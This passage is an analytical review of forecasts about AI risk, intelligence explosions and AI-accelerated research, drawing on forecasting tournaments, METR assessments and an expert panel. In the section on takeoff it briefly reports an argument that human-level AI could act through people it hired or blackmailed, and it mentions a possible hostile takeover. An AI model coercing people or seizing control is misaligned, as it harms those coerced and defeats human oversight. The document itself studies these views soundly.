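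Differing worldviews are the most plausible of the explanations, but also the least tested. The institute noticed the pattern in forecasters' written reasons and didn't measure worldviews separately from opinions about AI. "Worldview" is also partly a label for whatever the other explanations don't account for. Personality, training and social pressure might explain some of the pattern too.

### What the camps shared

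Both camps expected powerful AI this century but disagreed about what would happen after it arrived. Powerful AI here means AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of thought. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

The sceptics also estimated a much higher risk over a longer period and for a wider range of harms. At a participant's suggestion, the institute asked about the risk of AI causing extinction, the loss of at least half the population, or a fall in typical human well-being below 4 out of 10.

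| First bad outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned camp's medians imply a 40% risk over 1,000 years, and the sceptics' medians imply 30%. The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because medians, unlike means, need not sum to 100%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over this period.

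Much of the increase in the sceptics' risk estimate comes from the wider definition. Under it, the sceptics put the risk before 2100 at 7.6%, about 60 times their estimate for an existential catastrophe, and extending the period to 1,000 years raises it only fourfold. Nearly all of that 7.6% comes from futures in which people survive but are miserable, or in which half of them die. The sceptics' median for low well-being caused by people misusing AI was 4%, twice the concerned camp's. A planner who cares about dictatorship or mass suffering as well as extinction would see much less disagreement between the camps than there is in the headline numbers.

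The two sides differed most over the speed of change. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450 and three of the eleven sceptics said never. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. The highest estimate among the sceptics (11.2%) was below the lowest among the concerned participants (15%).

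Since sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100, they left about 350 years or more for the remaining step. They expected slow progress in robotics and a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned camp. Concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research and could act without robots, through computers and people it had hired or blackmailed.

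This is in effect a disagreement about takeoff, but the institute didn't ask anyone how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, and the researchers list the sceptics' view on it as an open question. The 2450 date is a poor substitute because it could refer to a hostile takeover or to people gladly leaving decisions to AI. Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily see the change as bad.

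Even if participants had agreed on a forecast of very fast growth, they would still have disagreed about the risk. Ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took fast growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

### Whether the selection guaranteed the result

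The two groups may have kept disagreeing because the participants were chosen for their disagreement. The sceptics' forecasts were still under 1% after four months of argument in the tournament, so the institute had in effect picked people whom the case for AI risk had already failed to persuade. The organisers chose concerned participants who could present that side clearly, and many of them worked on AI safety. Neither group was likely to be typical in its willingness to change its mind.

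The objection is a strong reason not to use the study to measure how often debate changes minds, but a weaker reason to doubt that the disagreement persisted. Choosing people for their extreme answers should produce some convergence by chance, because extreme answers partly reflect error, which tends to shrink when people answer again. Few people changed their minds in the tournament either, though its organisers hadn't chosen them because they disagreed.

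The selection matters least for the study's main purpose of finding out why these particular people disagreed. Ignorance of the other side's arguments should explain disagreement between strong opponents especially well, but it doesn't seem to explain it here.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* provides a rough comparison. It describes a survey of researchers who had worked with their intellectual opponents, in which about 34% of the answers reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Among the 22 AI forecasters, 15 changed their number for a reason other than a typing error, though usually by little. Scientists in such projects can learn something new by running a study together, whereas the forecasters had only arguments and the news. The news seems to have moved the concerned camp at least as much as the arguments did.

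### The same dispute on a podcast

Another way to avoid the selection problem is to study people who never agreed to debate each other. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show on which many prominent AI researchers have appeared. The models broke each argument into premises about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The researchers then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved.

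The models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk and classified 82% as having conflicting conclusions. If people disagreed equally about every kind of premise, the two columns below would match.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

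The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. The sceptical and concerned forecasters in the 2023 debate argued about much the same things.

Koçak and colleagues say that the 2023 debate supports their own conclusion that the dispute comes from disagreement about causes and forecasts, not from moral conflict. The two studies are consistent on forecasts, but the 2023 debate is weak evidence about morals. Participants estimated probabilities, and people with opposite values can give the same probability, so the estimates were unlikely to reveal a moral disagreement.

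The podcast method also has no category for disagreement over how far to trust a long theoretical argument, which seemed to be the deepest difference in 2023. A sceptic who distrusts such arguments and a concerned participant who accepts them would appear to disagree about causes. The models also had to supply missing premises, since 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This is reassuring about the extraction, but less so about the later step of deciding which disagreements are roots.

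Koçak and colleagues are hopeful that research and critical tests can narrow disagreements about causes. The 2023 participants spent eight weeks looking for such tests. The best one they found would remove about 5% of the median pair's disagreement by the end of 2030, and most of that reduction would come if testers looked for dangerous abilities and didn't find them.

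## Forecasts of AI speeding up AI research

The 2023 debate did not settle how fast superintelligence would follow human-level AI. In August 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and METR addressed part of that question in a small pilot study. Eight AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%.

### How the loop would work

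Companies improve AI by training models with more computing power and by finding better algorithms. Effective compute combines the two. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same performance, its effective compute is four times as large. Finding better algorithms takes labour from researchers and computing power for experiments. An intelligence explosion could start if AI took over enough of that labour, since better algorithms would then also produce better researchers.

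Experiments still need chips, however fast researchers work, and good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that researchers must manage ambiguous goals and often wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has helped.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, estimated how much these obstacles matter. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers a doubling of the overall pace while computing power grows no faster than before. Better algorithms then have to supply the whole increase:

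speed-up needed in algorithms = 1 + (k − 1) / s

Here k is the speed-up in overall progress and s is the share of progress that came from algorithms at the start. To double the overall pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast if that share was a half, or 2.5 times as fast if it was two-thirds. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3.

She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for some uncertainty, she gets a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, because ideas get harder to find. Her rough guess for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. Such self-reports may be too high. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says an earlier fourfold figure from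 the company was probably overstated.

On the same assumptions, tripling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve four to five times as fast, which would take 16 to 25 times as much labour. The pilot therefore asked about a much larger change than "three times faster" suggests.

People also disagree about what the current use of AI in research means. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, some observers see it as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that companies may need more and more automation just to keep progress at its present speed.

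### What the pilot asked

METR asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. A year's progress would then take four months or less. For example, if effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in six years, and matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year.

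Applying this definition requires deciding when two models built with different algorithms perform equally well. Earlier research often compared how well models predict text, but that leaves out what they gain from later training, such as learning to reason through a problem. METR's definition relies instead on an imagined panel of experts, who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value. The measure is then how much more computing power a team would need to match the newer model using the old algorithms, with about three months to adapt them.

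Economic value is closer than text prediction to what a planner cares about. But the panel is hypothetical, so nobody can look up the answer, and two careful panels might disagree. Some participants' written reasons also suggested that they understood the question differently from one another.

Participants made further forecasts on the assumption that AI had passed one of three tests of research ability:

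| Assumed result | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day | little change | little change |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | above 50% | some much more sceptical |

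If AI succeeded at the month-long projects, the gap between experts and superforecasters would narrow from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing the result would resolve most of the disagreement, but this is true only if AI succeeds. Suppose both groups think success has a 25% chance, and treat each median as one person's forecast. If AI failed, the experts would stay at about 20% but the superforecasters would fall to about 5%, widening the gap to 15 points.

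The experts' median hardly moved, perhaps because they already expected AI to manage such projects, or because they thought other things limit research. Their answer about replacing researchers fits the second explanation better. If they expected success on month-long projects to lead to a tripling, their forecast should have risen well above 20.5%, unless they were already almost certain of that success.

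Participants dismissed RE-Bench for several reasons. One thought it very likely that AI would reach the score in question, roughly what the best people achieve. Another put the chance at 50% or more but expected developers to train their systems for the test, with gains that would transfer little to other work. A third thought the benchmark doesn't test novelty or open-ended planning, which research needs.

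Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely. They thought the most likely source of rapid gains was the training done after a model has learned to predict text.

### What would follow a tripling

METR also asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

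The gap between the experts and the superforecasters remained when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Both raised their forecasts by similar proportions, which added far more percentage points to the experts' higher starting estimate. If an acceleration doubled each group's estimate, the experts would go from 18% to 36% and the superforecasters from 0.5% to 1%.

The written reasons suggest that the groups were imagining different events. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use massively. Superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would cause such changes, because they expected technical barriers, physical barriers and human intervention to limit it. The camps in the 2023 debate had disagreed in a similar way about what powerful AI would do.

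### Eighteen people

One of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had done machine learning research. All had some experience forecasting AI trends. METR warns that these eight don't represent AI experts in general, and that some of the medians are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

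Even if the eight had been a random sample, there would be a 7% chance that at least seven of them fell on the same side of the typical expert's view, so a 93% confidence interval for that view runs from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. Because the answers are so far apart, this interval can be very wide, and the difference between 20% and 8% could easily be due to who happened to take part.

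Papers that cite these forecasts don't always include these warnings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites the pilot as predicting an "8–20% chance". Those figures are the medians of two groups, but the phrase reads like one group's range of uncertainty. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the study a pilot and separates the groups, but then describes forecasters' estimates as rising to 18% if AI succeeds at month-long projects. Only the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, and the experts' median was already higher.

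### A bubble or better agents

Later in 2025 the institute asked a much larger group about the same loop. Between 20 November and 20 December, its standing panel of AI forecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered questions designed to elicit forecasts about AI improving AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Apart from one on a coding benchmark, the main questions were about companies and their data centres.

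| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance that three companies with at most five full-time staff are each worth $10 billion | by end of 2032 | by end of 2033 |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres at the end of 2030 (36 gigawatts in 2024) | 92 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts |
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with at most a year's experience, end of 2040 (now 7%) | 7.8% | 10% |

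The median expert also expected the leading AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million in late 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. This means growth of about 7% a year until 2030 and 5% a year after that. If AI were taking over the companies' research, one might expect growth to speed up, so the median expert doesn't seem to be forecasting an intelligence explosion. But this evidence is weak, because investors could also mark down companies whose products rivals can copy, which would slow growth in value per employee even if AI were speeding up research.

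Forecasters gave opposed reasons for similar numbers. Some thought that high valuations and the rush to build data centres came from a financial bubble. Others expected AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, to raise companies' revenue dramatically without adding staff. Value per employee can't tell the two apart, because it is a product:

value per employee = (value / revenue) × (revenue / employees)

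Suppose a company has revenue of $710,000 per employee and is valued at 20 times its revenue, or $14.2 million per employee. That valuation would rise to about $20 million per employee if excited investors started paying 28 times revenue. It would also reach $20 million if investors still paid 20 times revenue and AI agents helped each employee bring in $1 million. If the excitement ends, the money for data centres and research may run out and AI progress may slow. Revenue from agents would pay for more research.

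Forecasters also gave different reasons for expecting low junior hiring. One expected companies to replace junior staff with contractors and AI tools, while others blamed the wider economy. A planner who treated these forecasts as an early sign of automation would count the forecasters who blamed the economy as expecting automation too.

### What METR found at Anthropic

By November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offered much more direct evidence on the loop. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on its models, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

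The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

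METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it, and they found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

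The company's speed surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The jump may instead be a one-off gain that OpenAI had already made in 2024. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed that year, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's didn't speed up similarly until late 2025. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but credits AI with most of the speed-up that has continued since. Outsiders can't check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. The public benchmark scores fit either explanation.

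Anthropic's progress doesn't meet the pilot's definition. At 1.9 times the old pace, two years would contain 3.8 years of progress, but the definition requires six. If the two-year period began in October 2025, the second year would have to contain about 4.1 years of progress at the old pace.

But METR measured Anthropic against a faster period than the pilot did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows the best score on its index growing about 90% faster after April 2024, just after the pilot's baseline ends. Multiplying that speedup by Anthropic's 1.9 would be wrong, because Anthropic's trend had no break in 2024. Using METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers instead gives about 1.9 × 1.4, or 2.7, years of progress in the year to October 2026, at the pace before April 2024. Adding 1.9 for the year before gives 4.6 years of progress in two years. That is not far below six,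 and the forecasters' deadline is still two years away. The calculation also assumes that points on a benchmark index track effective compute, which nobody has established.

Anthropic's own threshold is lower than the pilot's. Under its safety policy, the threshold is met if progress is, or will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra judged that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expects from future models.

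It is also unclear whether AI has passed the pilot's test of month-long projects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers on tasks of about 40 hours, or one working week. Later models are stronger, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Evaluators may therefore struggle to confirm the result that the forecasters tied their numbers to, even after it has happened.

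### OpenAI's pretraining data

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different measure, log-perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Models learn to predict text in pretraining, the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

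By this measure alone, OpenAI may already have made six years of progress in two years. The two years to November 2026 include 15 months at the 2022–25 pace and nine months at the new pace, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the new pace held for all nine months, the two years contain 1.25 + 0.75 × 7.1, or about 6.6 years of progress at the 2022–25 pace.

This still doesn't meet the pilot's definition, which replaced text prediction with economic value because text prediction misses later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. That stage can add a lot of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.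 Leaving out later training could make AI progress look slower or faster than it is. The pilot's baseline also begins in 2018, long before the first of the 13 models.

The slow stretch before February 2026 may also have been unusual. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released the accumulated gains from ordinary human research all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model that came out around the time of the break as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog, whereas if AI is doing much of the research, the decline should stay steep or get steeper.

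## The reasons an expert panel gave, 2025 to 2026

The standing panel that forecast company values and data centres in late 2025 began work in June 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its members about once a month, plans to continue for at least three years, and asks them to explain their forecasts in writing. After three surveys they had written 1.7 million words. Members often had different reasons for the same forecast and often drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

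### Who the panellists are

The first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited authors and technical staff at AI companies.

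Of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's main recruitment lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey. On the industry list, 3.5% did. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the experts who answered the first survey but only 14% of the group the institute wanted to represent, while staff of the top AI labs made up 8% of the respondents but 18% of that group. When the institute gave more weight to members of under-represented groups, its results hardly changed. But that correction works only if the lab employees who answered think like the ones who didn't.

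The institute pays experts $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, or about eight minutes a question, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. The median sceptic in the 2023 debate worked 80 hours. The panel does not discuss questions as a group, because debate had settled few disagreements in the 2022 tournament.

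### Reading the rationales

The public wrote roughly two-thirds of the 1.7 million words. The experts' rationales averaged 92 words each. For each question, the analysts compared the reasons people gave for high and low forecasts, grouped the arguments by theme, and quoted examples. On self-driving taxis, for instance, the themes included the state of the technology, costs, regulation and the weather.

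This method is good at finding the arguments that separate the two ends of the panel, but it shows less about the people in the middle. Murphy and colleagues use words such as "many" and "some" instead of counts to describe how common an argument was, so an argument that "some" forecasters made could have come from five people or fifty. The institute awards prizes for the best rationales, which gives panellists a reason to write a persuasive case that may differ from the reasons behind their forecasts.

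### Capabilities

The experts disagreed most clearly on a question about whether AI progress up to 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid, though both sides reasoned from the same recent history. One expert called the last three years of progress "qualitatively immense" and thought the next five could bring highly autonomous systems. Another saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress in the next five years.

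Forecasters who expected fast progress often extrapolated from METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. One of them took the results to imply that this length grows by a factor of 4 to 10 each year, and therefore that AI could do weeks or months of work by the late 2020s. If AI could complete one-hour tasks today, four years of fourfold growth would bring it to 256-hour tasks (about six working weeks), and four years of tenfold growth to 10,000-hour tasks (about five working years).

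Another panellist accepted the same trend and expected AI to do software tasks lasting weeks or months by 2030, but concluded that this "mostly seems like the moderate progress world". The rapid scenario also included company management, prize-winning novels and skilled robots, so forecasters had to decide how far success at software would carry over to those areas.

Many of the forecasters who expected slow progress thought that even moderate progress would need "a massive paradigm shift in AI technology", because language models had improved only incrementally. Others stressed reliability. One pointed out that self-driving cars had taken more than 15 years and over $100 billion, and that companies were still expanding their first robotaxi services. Forecasters who expected rapid progress replied that people had repeatedly underestimated AI and that it might soon improve itself.

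### Adoption

Some slow forecasters accepted that AI would improve quickly but expected people to take a long time to put it to use. "Every job looks easy for those not actually doing it", one wrote. Another listed earlier delays of about 15 years for the integrated circuit to change electronics, about 25 for computers, and 15 for the internet to produce the web, with another 10 or 15 before it changed lives. Fast forecasters answered that AI was already spreading much faster than those technologies had.

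The institute asked an open-ended question about barriers to adoption. The answers fell into nine groups, including unreliable systems, restrictive regulation, high costs, poor data, the difficulty of redesigning workflows, and a shortage of skilled workers.

Such reasons led to very different forecasts for self-driving taxis, which provided an estimated 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. The median expert expected 20% in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 8%. One expert with a high forecast noted that the taxi company Waymo had 1,500 cars and planned to have 3,500 by 2026, a 2.3-fold increase in a year. At that rate, Waymo would have about 104,000 cars by the end of 2030 and provide 2.5 million rides a day, or 18% of today's total.

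An expert with a low forecast argued that Waymo has to adapt its system to each region, "down to individual intersections", so its growth would be closer to linear. If Waymo added 2,000 cars every year, it would have about 11,500 by the end of 2030, enough for 2% of trips at the same number of rides per car. The two forecasters could agree on every fact about Waymo today and still differ ninefold, because they disagree about whether each new city makes the next one easier.

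### Physical limits

Panellists agreed more about robotics than about any other limit on the speed of progress to 2030. One roboticist expected sensors and communication delays to hold machines back "regardless of how good the brain is". Forecasters who expected slow progress also pointed to chips, training data and especially electricity, which one expected to be "the chief bottleneck to AI progress". Some who expected fast progress thought competition would lead companies and governments to spend enough to remove these limits.

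A subtler argument was that bottlenecks matter more as everything else speeds up. Suppose a research project takes ten months, six for analysis and four for laboratory experiments. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 months, and experiments take up 87% of that time. Even if the analysis were instant, the project would be only 2.5 times faster. One expert thought the economy might contain thousands or millions of such bottlenecks, which people would notice only once other processes were much faster.

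The panel's tenth survey, in June and July 2026, suggests that many experts take limits of this kind seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports their forecasts for a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields by 2030. The median expert still expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year recently, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. In the 2022 tournament's closing survey, "transformative AI" meant growth of more than 15%.

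Institutions can also limit the effects of AI progress. In the same survey, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, and 1.65 million if it was slow. Many panellists nevertheless doubted that treatments discovered by AI would do much in the near term, because poverty and inadequate health systems keep deaths high. Several others thought AI might reduce deaths by reducing poverty, even without new drugs.

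### Same forecast, different reasons

One question asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would mention AI methods in their abstracts in 2030. Many people gave low forecasts because they expected AI to become so common that researchers would no longer mention it, just as they don't mention using a computer. Others gave low forecasts because they expected unreliable AI to spread slowly through science. Planners therefore could not treat a low forecast alone as evidence of doubt about AI.

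Forecasters also gave different reasons for near-identical forecasts of life satisfaction. Across most groups and scenarios, the medians rose only from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040. Some forecasters noted that the world average had barely moved through a financial crisis and a pandemic. Others expected harm because they thought the new wealth wouldn't be widely shared and AI might cause a "crisis in human purpose". The first group would expect little to change whatever governments did, while the second might expect better policy to help.

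A question's wording can also hide disagreement. The institute dropped a question about AI in school lessons because forecasters had interpreted it in opposing ways. On a mathematics question, some forecasters gave low forecasts partly because of the two-year wait before anyone can receive the relevant prize.

In the ninth survey, forecasters also drew opposite conclusions from the same event. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Anthropic had recently chosen not to release its Mythos model. People who expected an early restriction took that decision as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected a late one argued that voluntary restraint makes government action less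 necessary.

The same survey asked about the risk of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median expert put it at 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier partly because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act in time to prevent one that large.

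Short summaries of the surveys can lose such differences. The fifth survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark, and Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected to the institute's summary of the results. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the full report tells "a very different story" and that "bullish" is the wrong word for the superforecasters' views. The company has an interest in the answer, but its complaint fits the pattern in the rationales.

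### Uncertainty and disagreement

The institute also measured how much of the spread in forecasts came from people who were individually unsure and how much from people who disagreed. For most quantities, panellists gave three numbers: a central forecast, a lower one with a 25% chance of being too high, and an upper one with a 25% chance of being too low. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's numbers, pooled the curves, and split the variance of the result:

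total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's average forecasts

Suppose Ines and Jonas forecast the share of work hours in which people will use AI. Ines gives even odds to 5% and 15%, so her average is 10 and her variance is 25. Jonas gives even odds to 15% and 25%, so his average is 20 and his variance is also 25. The variance between their averages is 25. The total variance is 50, half from their own uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

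The panel's experts were close to this even split. Across all questions that allowed the calculation, 49% of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. Among the public, only 37% came from people's own uncertainty.

Much of the spread in the pooled forecast would remain even if a debate ended all disagreement among the experts. If they all adopted the same central forecast but stayed as unsure as before, the variance would fall by 51% and the standard deviation by 30%. The median expert expected people to use generative AI in 18% of American work hours in 2030, and the middle half of the pooled forecast ran from 7.3% to 34.6%.

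On that question, disagreement among forecasters grew faster than their own uncertainty as the forecast date moved from 2025 to 2030. The standard deviation of the pooled forecast rose from 5.7 to 22 percentage points, while the share of variance from people's own uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%. This implies that, measured in standard deviations, uncertainty grew about 3.5-fold and disagreement about 4.5-fold. The pattern didn't hold for every question. In forecasts of the share of drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, the share of variance from disagreement fell from 59% for 2027 to 52% for 2040.

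Professional background explains little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups are small, so the study could have missed modest differences, but it found no support for the popular view that economists are sceptical and industry staff are optimistic.

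The calculation assumes that people's ranges accurately reflect their uncertainty. If experts were more unsure than their ranges suggest, their own uncertainty should make up more than half. The extremes of the fitted curves are also guesses, since nobody gave forecasts beyond the 25% and 75% points.

Neither half of the split includes errors shared by the whole panel. For the work-hours question, panellists saw a baseline of 2%, taken from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% was nine times the baseline but only about four times the revised midpoint. A higher baseline might have moved many forecasts in the same direction, and no measure of disagreement would have revealed the problem.

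### The same question nine months later

The institute plans to repeat some questions every year, which makes it possible to see whether people change their minds. The first repeated question was in the eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, about nine months after the original. The question was how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Panellists divided a probability of 100% among the top six levels.

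| Level | Comparable technology | Experts, spring 2026 | Superforecasters, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | From a leading brand of windscreen wipers (5) to credit cards or social media (7) | about 30% | about 34% |
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 10, epoch-defining | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

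In the 2025 survey, experts gave a 63% chance to level 8 or above, and the new figures add up to 70%. These averages come from somewhat different groups. For a fairer comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) looks at people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters. It averages the levels, weighted by the probabilities each person gave them.

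| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a point, and 11% fell by more than a point. One point is a lot on this scale. Someone who moved from 7.5 to 8.4 would be in the 74%, despite covering most of the distance between social media and electricity. The big moves in each direction also largely cancelled out, so the averages make the panel look steadier than its members were.

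Some of the movement may be noise, since people rarely give exactly the same probabilities when they answer a question again. The average level can also stay the same when beliefs change. A person who goes from being certain of level 8 to giving a 50% chance each to levels 7 and 9 has become much less sure, but their average is still 8.

Small changes to the forecasts can be reasonable, because nine months is about 5% of the time from summer 2025 to the end of 2040, and a forecaster who already expected fast progress would have little to revise when it came. But some of the progress surprised the panel. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard coding benchmark by the end of 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that a model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

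Whether such a surprise should change a forecast for 2040 depends on the reasons behind the forecast. Someone who thought language models would soon stop improving should raise their forecast considerably, but someone who thought electricity, regulation or slow-moving companies would limit AI's effects could reasonably change very little. The published averages combine both kinds of sceptic, so they don't show whether the panel was sensibly stable or too slow to update.

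A second repeat would help show whether forecasters update slowly. Several rises in a row would suggest that they do, since forecasters who expect their forecasts to rise should raise them immediately. The superforecasters are the most useful group to follow because they started lower and moved twice as far as the experts, which cut the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17. That could be the start of a long catch-up or a single correction.

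### AGI by 2050, if it comes this century

The eighth survey also asked about AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. A footnote in the institute's post describes the bar as beating the top human performance on most such tasks, which would be stricter.

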